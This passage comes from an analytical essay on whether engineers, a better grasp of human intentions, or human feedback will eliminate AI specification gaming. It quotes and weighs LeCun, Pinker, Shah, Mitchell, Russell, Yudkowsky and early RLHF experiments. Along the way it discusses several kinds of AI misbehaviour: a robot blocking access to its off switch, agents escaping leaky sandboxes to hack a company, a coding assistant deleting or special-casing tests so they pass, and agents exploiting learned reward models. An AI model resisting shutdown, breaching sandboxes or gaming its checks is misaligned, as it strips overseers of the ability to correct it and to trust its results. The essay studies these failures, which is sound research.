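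LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which are parts of the objective that penalise harm. He compared it to building cars without brakes. A safeguard term does work in Russell's model. If the penalty for pressing the button is 10, the robot's expected reward from pressing it is 1 − 10 = −9, so the best policy is to leave it alone.

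That term covers only the button. Suppose the robot can also lock the door to the room that contains its off switch, and the designers haven't penalised that. Locking the door brings the expected reward back to 1, so it becomes the best policy. Zador had made a similar point for the opposite purpose, arguing that an all-powerful robot would have endless ways to protect itself without killing anyone, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Designers would need another term for each way the robot could prevent shutdown, unless they found one general term that covered them all.

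Near the end of the thread, LeCun said he hoped everyone could accept that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them to correct bad effects "whenever they emerge". He added that people should be able to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as they educate children. He granted that good objectives are hard to design and that there would be mistakes, as there were when early jetliners lost wings. But he disputed the risk of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has an objective nobody can modify.

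His argument assumes that faults in an objective become apparent, that they do so before they become very damaging, that developers can change the objective, and that they will. A fault gets fixed only if all four hold. If each held for 95 percent of faults, independently of the others, engineers would fix about 81 percent (0.95⁴) and leave 19 percent unfixed. That may be acceptable when a fault wastes some computing time, but not when a single one could be fatal. Bengio guessed that part of the disagreement was that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

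### Two more holders of the view

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had made much the same case four years earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his reply to the website Edge's question about machines that think, Pinker (2015) called it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went. They would need only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws and cars. On the omitted-variable argument, he wrote that a machine so clever at one goal that it tramples the others is a worry only if AI arrives faster than people can design fail-safe precautions.

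Some within safety research shared this view, including Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded on 6 August 2019, he said there was roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without further work by people motivated by the long-term future, though he called the figure extremely rough. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to correct it along the way, and researchers to fix safety problems rather than patch around them and redeploy.

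Shah's 90 percent estimate concerns extinction, not the chance that engineers will remove any given case of gaming. The estimate could be right even if he is wrong about whether engineers will remove those cases.

### Noticing the fault

LeCun cited Facebook as an example of a company correcting bad side effects after they emerged, which he considered unremarkable. Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs, the number of times users click on what it shows them, several years before the exchange. About two years before the exchange, it had also stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. It took measures against clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared.

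Russell said that the example supported his argument. Facebook's platform was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. Clickthrough can rise whether users value or regret what they click on, so somebody had to look at something other than the objective to notice the fault.

Some faults are easy to see. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat circle in flames could tell that it was not racing. Russell argued that regulators can measure and tax an externality (a cost that falls outside a transaction) such as a factory's pollution, but that the harm from a system that changes what people want or believe is very hard to assess. He advised against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because the learner will find out how to manipulate them. The people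 who should report the fault may then be the ones the system has misled.

Shah's interviewers also pressed him on whether a system might fail in ways nobody recognised before developers released a bigger version. Shah expected researchers to notice if a system hid information from them and then to investigate. He admitted that they might not be able to tell that it was doing so on purpose to get a better reward, and that he had no particular argument for why this could not happen. He had some hope that more powerful systems would be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts similar to the ones people use.

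### Noticing it in time

Pinker expected engineers to have plenty of time to fix such faults. He wrote that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and that incremental implementations would provide feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Progress was faster than he expected. By February 2026 even LeCun, a persistent critic of language models, acknowledged that AI systems could pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads, though he asked why they still could not run a household robot.

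Shah used "slow take-off" to mean gradual progress, even if it was fast by the calendar. A system twice as capable as a person would come before one three times as capable, and people would learn about the stronger system's risks from the weaker one's failures. He thought AI would fail in less serious ways before it could cause extinction, and his confidence rested mostly on gradual progress exposing faults while they did little damage. If instead a system went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent or perhaps more, though he trusted that number even less than his others.

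Bengio's objection applies even if progress is gradual. In the last comment of the thread, he wrote that as agents become smarter, they can more easily cheat by exploiting the gap between their objective and what people want. Each gap also does more damage, which leaves little time and warning to react. For example, if a fault does 1,000 dollars of damage a day and engineers need 30 days to find and repair it, the loss is 30,000 dollars. If the next system does the same job in a thousand times as many places, the loss is 30 million dollars unless engineers find and repair the fault a thousand times faster. Bengio also expected cheating to become easier, so the number of faults would rise as well.

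Bengio thought it reasonable to believe that people would be able to handle misaligned objectives in the future, but he was not certain, and he found Russell's approach to the problem attractive.

### Changing the objective

LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education shape human behaviour only from outside. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a system's handlers could teach it to behave.

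Engineers can change a faulty objective, but doing so does not by itself change a system that has already learned from it. LeCun himself noted that the AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. Shah described training as leaving behind a set of heuristics that tend to go along with high reward. He thought this made systems easier to correct than the single-minded maximisers of the classic arguments, and pointed out that one can persuade people to pursue different goals. But engineers who correct a faulty objective still have to train out the habits the system learned from the old one.

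Bengio suggested that future systems might foil attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, two neural networks train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from the generator's, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Bengio replied that networks trained to evaluate others in this way tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a discriminator that has stopped learning ends up making only one kind of output.

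That failure is specification gaming of a learned grader. A GAN works because the discriminator keeps learning, so the comparison supports LeCun's claim that objectives must be updatable. It also suggests that the updating may never end.

### Patches and repairs

LeCun's comparison with brakes also assumes that developers want safe products and are competent to build them. Russell replied that they build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time", because standard practice in AI is to assume that the objective is fixed and known. Richard Mallah, another participant, pointed to the strong economic pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell added that Facebook's platform belonged to a corporation that itself pursues a fixed objective, profit. LeCun regarded this as a problem of law, economics and policy that has nothing to do with AI as such. He may be right, but the fault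 will still go unfixed if the company has no interest in fixing it.

In a newsletter about five months after the interview, Shah wrote that a likely crux of his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was whether the machine learning community would actually solve the problems or would apply "a bandaid fix that doesn't scale". He did not know why people's intuitions differed. As evidence for his view, he cited research on fairness. After people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem, though companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime. Shah thought the companies were right to do so because the benefits outweighed the harm.

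A reader of the newsletter replied with an example from image generation. Until about 2014, researchers judged image models largely by likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes real images. GANs then produced much more convincing pictures, and researchers adopted new measures that suited GANs. As the reader recalled it, people realised only later that GANs scored terribly on likelihood and left out entire classes of images. Most attempts to fix this felt like hacks to the reader, who feared that safety would go the same way, with fixes just good enough to keep the problem from looking urgent.

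Shah replied that machine learning researchers do this only where the results don't immediately matter. People who want attractive pictures, for example, may not care that a model leaves out some kinds of picture. He expected people to take a problem seriously if its consequences were grave and the evidence for it was strong. He argued similarly that the risk to a developer of racing ahead carelessly outweighs the benefit, because extinction would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

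This defence works best for catastrophes. By the same reasoning, companies would keep deploying systems that game their objectives in minor, tolerable ways, just as they kept deploying unfair ones. Someone who agreed with Shah in 2019 therefore had no reason to expect minor gaming to disappear, and some reason to expect developers to accept it.

### Repairing each fault or ending the whole class

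"Engineers will fix it" can mean that they will repair each instance of gaming as it turns up, or that they will eliminate the problem altogether, so that new systems stop gaming their objectives. The two forecasts disagree about whether new cases will keep appearing, but both imply that an instance of gaming will not persist once engineers repair it.

| What happens | If engineers repair each instance | If engineers end the class |
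|---|---|---|
| A new kind of system games its objective | Expected | Contradicts the forecast |
| After a repair, the system finds a different exploit | Expected | Contradicts the forecast |
| The same exploit survives repeated attempts to remove it | Contradicts the forecast | Contradicts the forecast |
| After a repair, gaming continues where inspectors rarely see it | Contradicts the forecast | Contradicts the forecast |

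LeCun's statements fit the first column of forecasts much better. He insisted that objectives stay updatable and said that people must correct bad effects whenever they emerge, which would be unnecessary if he expected this class of failure to end. His remark that the feared behaviours were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective" sounds more like a prediction that it would end. But he was talking about robots that kill or disable people, and he then listed what people could do if the terms failed.

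LeCun's analogies support opposite predictions. One was to early jetliners, whose wings engineers strengthened. Each repair to a fault like that lasts, so accidents become rare, and the same holds for Pinker's table saws. But LeCun also compared objectives to laws and contracts, which societies must keep modifying to close loopholes, and people who live under laws keep searching for new ones. The legal analogy fits gaming better, because the training algorithm keeps trying variations and reinforces whatever raises the score. On that analogy, LeCun should have expected a continuing supply of new exploits and corrections.

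Pinker's claim was weaker. Feedback at every stage implies that some faults will occur, and he did not say whether they would become rarer.

Shah's forecast was the boldest of the three because he expected solutions that scale, meaning they keep working in more capable systems. If every new model needed a new patch for the same problem, that would count against Shah's position but not LeCun's. Shah listed evidence that would change his mind, including historical case studies of how people have dealt with new technologies and analyses of how AI researchers handle problems.

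All three committed themselves to the view that gaming would stay correctable, but none forecast in 2015 or 2019 that it would stop recurring. A well-documented failure to remove a known kind of gaming despite serious effort would therefore count against them, but a long list of new incidents doesn't.

### What LeCun and Shah hold in 2026

LeCun has left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He still holds the view for similar reasons, though his examples have changed. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" and will come progressively, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). In Seoul that October he said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, 박 (2026)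 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

His confidence in fine-tuning is in tension with a complaint he made in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He said that however many questions developers fine-tune a language model on, there is always a long tail of others on which it may give nonsense. He was talking about wrong answers, and gaming did not come up. But if fine-tuning works case by case and the cases never run out, the same limit should apply to dangerous answers.

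In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called this and other incidents with AI agents that year "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

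In 2019 LeCun had placed the safeguards in the system's objective. Here he faulted the barriers around the system and did not suggest that the agents' objectives needed correcting. Calling the incident preventable defends only part of his earlier argument, that developers *can* stop such things. In 2019 he had also assumed they would be too sensible to leave out the safeguards, and by his own account the developers at some of the leading AI companies were not. He might reply that they will learn from the embarrassment, as aircraft makers did. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he made a similar argument at a Paris technology fair in 2026, saying that email brought spam and scams and people fixed those too. Spam still arrives every day, but filters catch most of it, so "fixed" here means kept under control.

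He has made a stronger claim about future systems. *Steering the future of AI*, dig.watch's summary of a 2025 discussion, reports that he expects AI with built-in guardrails that make it safe by construction. That would end this class of failure, but it is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet.

Shah now heads the work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, which published the interview in June 2026. Shah still thinks catastrophe is unlikely by default and still expects to see many of the problems in advance and act on them. If developers train a system by reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week, he said, the default prediction is that it will learn to take opportunities to reward hack within that week. He does not think this makes the system likely to seize power,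 which would take much longer-term ambitions.

He has also explained in more detail why repairs are hard. A model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, including speed, languages, following instructions and safety, and improving one has unforeseen effects on others. Developers can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. When a problem appears after release, they mostly leave the model alone and adjust filters outside it, which are quicker to update but cannot solve everything. Such a filter is close to what Shah in 2019 called patching around a problem, although a company may reasonably use one while it works on something better.

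He also does not take much comfort from the good behaviour of current models. His original worry was the difficulty of overseeing systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, and he said that present systems are not yet like that. He expects capabilities to grow smoothly from one model to the next, but thinks a model's tendency to misbehave could change a good deal between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects.

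## The expectation that understanding human intentions would remove gaming

LeCun expected engineers to notice a bad objective and change it. Other sceptics thought that a sufficiently capable system would need less correction, because working out what people mean is part of being intelligent. On this view, systems game their objectives when they are not capable enough to understand the purpose, so gaming should decline as their understanding improves.

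Steven Pinker held both views. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he discussed the stories that writers on AI risk tell. In one, an AI floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. In another, an AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip to maximise happiness. Pinker called such stories "self-refuting" because they assume a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but so foolish that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He wrote that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of working out from context what a speaker intends. He added that only in a television comedy does a robot respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the maître d' over its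 head.

### From knowing what people mean to doing it

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system capable enough to do demanding work, or serious harm, can tell what people mean by the objectives they give it.
2. A system that can tell what people mean acts on it.
3. So a capable system does not satisfy the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose.

Hardly anyone on either side denies that capable AI systems would understand human intentions. The two sides disagree about whether that understanding would lead the systems to do what people intend. For example, someone selling a car with a hidden fault may understand perfectly what the buyer wants and sell it anyway.

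Pinker's text makes the second premise harder to defend. Earlier in the same passage, he argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He makes this point to show that clever machines would not automatically want to dominate people. But if goals are extraneous, so is the goal of doing what a speaker intends. The ability to balance conflicting goals doesn't supply that goal. A system can balance only the goals it has, so an AI that gives no weight to the town faces no conflict between protecting it and maintaining the water level.

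In June 2020, Stuart Russell challenged Steven Pinker's claim that the disaster stories refute themselves, in a conversation published as Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker accepted that intelligence and goals are separate, an idea he traced to the philosopher David Hume, but repeated his claim. Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a system always behaves as people would wish. That definition removes the problem but leaves open how to build such a system. Pinker then said that a powerful optimiser pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent". Russell replied that adding goals would not solve the problem, because any list of goals amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and the list will leave something out. For example, nobody would think to include the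 colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it.

Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but he still thought the disaster stories had little to do with real engineering. He also suggested that reasoning might lead to moral behaviour, because anyone whose interests depend on how others treat them has to persuade those others, and "only my interests count" persuades nobody. This argument may hold for people living among equals, but it gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a system that can achieve its goals without anyone's goodwill.

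Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the second premise described a small engineering task. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argued that an AI able to manipulate people as Bostrom feared would need a good understanding of what they consider moral. Once it had that, he wrote, "it is hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting it to follow their morality. He suggested choosing admirable people who have died, so that the AI could not manipulate their preferences, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would learn what they disapproved of from their biographies.

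Davis did not claim that understanding alone produces good behaviour. In his proposal, somebody still has to give the instruction and the AI has to follow it. He also wanted precautions that would be unnecessary if understanding guaranteed obedience: an off switch that the machine could not block, and conventional, well-understood programs in charge of power grids and nuclear weapons.

### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

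Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, tried to defend the second premise with a logical argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Loosemore imagined the programmers telling the AI that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip must come from an error in its reasoning, and argued that the disaster stories make sense only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore called the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the system never considers that its reasoning may have gone wrong once it has reached a conclusion.

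Loosemore argued that a very intelligent system would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it cuts its searches short for lack of resources. If it still treated its conclusions as beyond question, its design would contain a contradiction. He expected the system to notice this and redesign itself so that many weak constraints, drawn from the whole context, would guide each decision. He believed that human minds already work this way, and noted that about seven billion of them existed, while no general intelligence of the rigid kind did.

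An AI's doubt about its own reasoning helps only if that reasoning could be mistaken. If its goal is to do what its programmers meant by "happiness", their protest is evidence that it has misread the goal, and a system aware of its own fallibility should stop. But if its goal is a high reading from a program that scores brain activity, the protest reveals no mistake, because the drips do produce a high reading. Loosemore's argument therefore works for systems whose goal already refers to what people meant, and the difficulty is to build one. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the paper, Loosemore expected the redesign to make the system only "less unstable, and (probably) safer", whereas in 2014 he had written that the system would make itself safe.

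Loosemore also discussed a safeguard he called checking code, which compares the system's motivation with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011. He objected that a system designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a system that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. Loosemore is right if the system can do nothing until the programmers approve, but Yudkowsky is right if it is designed to maximise their approval. That depends on the system's designers, and greater intelligence would not turn one design into the other.

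### Mitchell's argument from upbringing

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, denied that a machine could have general intelligence and alien goals at the same time. In October 2019, her article *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* responded to Russell's new book, *Human Compatible*, which gives the example of a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating humanity. Mitchell argued that people could not simply insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities, as a result of its place in human society, and its pursuit of them would be subject to "the common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist".

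This would make the second premise true in a different way, because the machine would acquire its understanding of people and its regard for them together. Mitchell's evidence was human intelligence, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from reasoning. She admitted she could not prove her view. Human beings are also imperfect evidence for it, since some understand other people very well and use that understanding to cheat them.

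### The genie that knows but doesn't care

AI risk theorists had answered much of this before Pinker and Mitchell wrote. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting events until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. The pump doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each correction rules out one terrible outcome but leaves others possible. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

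Taken alone, this does not answer Pinker, who could say that the pump kills your mother precisely because it understands nothing. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, dealt with a machine that does understand in a September 2013 essay about a genie that knows what the wisher meant but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the essay's central passage. In it, Bensinger argues that programmers write the first version of the system's objective when they understand human values only imperfectly, and that their mistakes go on determining what the system does even once it is clever enough to understand those values fully. They could try adding an instruction to adopt better values once the system can recognise them, but they would have to write that instruction in code as well, before any system existed that could tell what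 they meant by it.

A technical agenda from MIRI, which Barnett quotes in its 2017 version, draws a parallel with human evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. People who learn this do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent, or wish to bring their desires into line with the process that shaped them. The agenda concludes that designers must build a system to pursue the intended goals, because being clever enough to work them out is not sufficient.

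MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) applied the same reasoning to Davis's review, arguing that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. MIRI also objected to the timing of Davis's proposal. If the programmers write the rule about admirable people before the AI is clever, they depend on their own fallible definitions of terms such as "preference". If they wait and let the clever AI interpret the rule, they already need some reason to trust it.

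Bensinger describes a system that has a fixed objective before it gains its understanding. Developers train language models in roughly the opposite order, first on an enormous amount of human writing and then to be useful assistants. They can therefore tell a model in plain English what they want, which the programmers in Bensinger's essay could not do. But they still have to train it to act on what they tell it, and Davis thought that step would be easy.

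### An assistant told to make the tests pass

Suppose a program that calculates delivery charges fails 3 of its 12 automated tests, and its owner tells a coding assistant to "make all the tests pass". The assistant could repair the program, delete the three tests, or add code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers. After any of these changes, no tests would fail. A modern language model asked in a separate conversation which one the owner wants would almost certainly choose the repair.

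Pinker's argument implies that an assistant with this much understanding will make the repair. Deleting the tests would misread the request, as lifting the maître d' does. The owner wants passing tests, but she also wants correct charges and a truthful record of what works, and balancing these goals is what Pinker meant by intelligence.

According to risk theory, the assistant's behaviour depends on what training reinforced. Suppose the assistant was trained on thousands of similar tasks, with rewards from a program that runs the tests. On the hard tasks, an honest repair passed 40 percent of the time and recognising the inputs passed 95 percent of the time, so training rewarded the shortcut more than twice as often per attempt. Those pass rates would stay the same even if the assistant's accuracy at saying what the owner wants improved from 60 percent to 99 percent.

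Defenders of the understanding view have a good reply in the case of language models. Programmers who write about failing tests mostly discuss how to fix the code. A model that learns from their writing picks up the habit of fixing the code along with the knowledge, much as Mitchell expected objectives and social judgement to develop together. Reward from the test program would then have to overcome that habit, and how often it does so is an empirical question.

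Counting cases can distinguish the two views. Suppose the assistant attempts 1,000 tasks and can correctly state what the owner wants in 990 of them. If gaming comes only from misunderstanding, it can occur in at most 10 tasks. If inspectors find gaming in 60 tasks, the assistant understood what the owner wanted in at least 50 of them. Records of coding agents from 2025 and 2026 include cases in which the agent could say that its shortcut was not what the user wanted.

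A fall in gaming would not by itself confirm that understanding human intentions removes gaming, because an assistant that gets better at programming can pass more tests honestly without understanding its users any better. A fair comparison needs tasks that stay hard to solve honestly and a separate measure of what the assistant understands.

### Why this is the clearest rival, and what it covers

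LeCun's position was compatible with new cases of gaming continuing to appear, as long as engineers could correct them. The understanding view is that gaming will decline as systems get better at grasping what people mean. According to risk theory, better understanding alone will not cause that decline. Frequent gaming by systems that demonstrably understand their instructions would therefore count against the understanding view and fit risk theory.

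For example, a reader might give such gaming a probability of 10 percent if the understanding view is right and 60 percent if risk theory is right, a likelihood ratio of 6. The second figure should be well below 100 percent because Bensinger and MIRI argued that a system *could* understand people without caring what they meant, which leaves room for developers to build one that does care.

These numbers apply to someone who expected gaming to decline steadily as understanding improved, and not all the sceptics predicted that. Mitchell was writing about general intelligence, which she thought would take "many decades, if not centuries" to create. A coding assistant that cheats in 2025 doesn't contradict her unless it counts as generally intelligent, and she gave no test for that. If her view gives such cheating a 50 percent chance, the ratio falls to 1.2. Loosemore also wrote about complete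 general intelligences, and Davis about an AI with very powerful understanding.

Pinker's argument is more open to testing. He thought the idea of artificial general intelligence was barely coherent, and he aimed his "self-refuting" charge at stories about nearly all-powerful machines. But he supported it with a general claim that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, which he illustrated with a robot told to grab a waiter. He set no level of capability below which the claim stops applying, so it is reasonable to test it on a system that interprets everyday instructions well.

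Mitchell returned to the subject in December 2022 in a Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, where she wrote that computers frequently misconstrue what people want. One programmer connected a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. An image classifier produced suspiciously good results because it was using how long each file took to open, which differed slightly between classes.

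Neither machine understood what its designer wanted, so these cases fit the view that understanding would remove gaming as well as they fit risk theory. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell called the ability to grasp humanlike concepts an essential first step towards teaching machines ethics, which is a more cautious claim than that understanding is enough. She still expected a general AI's goals to develop through its social and cultural upbringing. She also argued that researchers could not even define the alignment problem until they knew how far intelligence can be separated from the rest of life.

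### The quarrel over what risk theorists had predicted

Language models soon showed much of the understanding that Mitchell had found missing. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that this counted against MIRI's writers. He claimed they had described two tasks as hard. The first was to produce a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second was to get an AI to care about that function's judgments. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant, so Barnett argued that the first task now looked easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and he later regretted wording that led many readers to think so.

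Yudkowsky rejected this in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into the system's preferences, rather than its predictions. Bensinger added that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that computers would master language years before superintelligence arrived, Yudkowsky would not have thought this solved a major part of the problem. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to his essay about wishes, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He pointed out that the essay's Outcome Pump is not an AI, and that his subject was the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to value.

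The old texts support Yudkowsky's denial as far as superintelligence is concerned. Risk theorists did not expect a superintelligence to be too stupid to know what people wanted. Bensinger's 2013 genie, MIRI's 2015 answer to Davis and the technical agenda all describe a system that understands people and does something else.

But the old texts also support Barnett's narrower claim. Barnett quotes a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. So Soares treated writing the objective as a serious problem in its own right.

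MIRI's writers were also wrong about when understanding would arrive. In the same comments, one critic wrote that everybody agreed about superintelligence and that the dispute was entirely about what happens before it. According to Barnett, Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a 2010 remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

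How much this matters for safety depends on what developers can do with a model that understands people. One participant in the discussion compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers. That is also a short instruction that yields ordinary human judgement, but nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can be built into the system and follow its reasoning. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the aim should instead be systems that follow instructions in safe ways, a standard that tolerates far more error than Yudkowsky's "entire human morality" does.

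A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, people on the forum LessWrong often imagined an AI that followed an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can" so literally that the result was disastrous. Language models usually don't do this. His observation counts against the broom as a picture of how such systems handle instructions, and against perverse instantiation when the goal is a sentence in English.

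It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the user's instruction is only one of the objectives involved. The assistant in the delivery example also has habits that its training rewarded, which the owner may not know about. It can understand her instruction exactly as she meant it and still use a shortcut that worked thousands of times on the test program.

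## The expectation that richer data and human feedback would remove gaming, and how it fared

A test program rewards a coding assistant whenever the tests pass, but a person who reads the code can see when the assistant has only deleted them. This suggests another remedy for gaming, in which the system learns its objective from people's judgements instead of from a written specification. The feedback view is that this will end gaming, given enough good data. It requires less of the machine than the understanding view does, because developers have to train the system to act on people's intentions.

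LeCun proposed that a system's handlers should be able to train part of its objective. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio had some hope for the same idea. He thought learned values might cope better with unforeseen cases than hard rules like those in much of the legal system. Neither said that gaming would stop. By then, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had been training systems on human judgements for two years, and their papers from 2017 to 2019 describe what they hoped for and what went wrong.

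### How judgements become a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent in a game or a simulated robot body using scores from a reward model. While the agent learned, a person watched pairs of its video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. Throughout, the researchers adjusted the reward model to match the person's choices.

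The adjustment needs a rule that turns reward into a prediction about choices. Let S₁ and S₂ be the total reward that the model assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

If the network's predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted probability P that the person prefers the first is about 0.73. The training penalty is −ln of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second, and the larger penalty changes the network's weights more. People made several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each task and saw less than 1 percent of the agent's behavior.

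*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers chose the best of four continuations or summaries, the researchers trained a reward model on those choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 on the reward model's scores. The researchers also added a penalty for diverging from the original model. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, its penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, where β is a number the researchers choose.

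The researchers used the penalty partly because a learned reward is reliable only for text similar to what the labellers saw. In one test they removed the penalty and trained GPT-2 to score highly on a program that rates how positive a text is. The model's continuations included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

### Gaming in the first experiments

All these projects reported gaming. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The researchers corrected this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They also warned that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

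Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the same work, that a person "can spot and correct any undesired behaviours". They also reported that the agent gamed its reward if the feedback stopped early. In the video game Pong, it learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly. Christiano and colleagues traced this to a reward model trained only on judgements from the start of the run. That model had captured only part of the goal, so the agent avoided losing points but did not try to score.

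A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of stopping feedback more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward climbed while the real game score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, an annotator could mark an exploit as bad soon after it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that a human in the loop was effective in preventing it "in Atari".

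This is the best early result for the feedback view, but in most of the runs the annotator was a program that compared clips by their true game score, so it couldn't misjudge them. Human contractors did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of them tried to encourage the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring. Their ratings created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a useless behaviour because the reward model scored it well.

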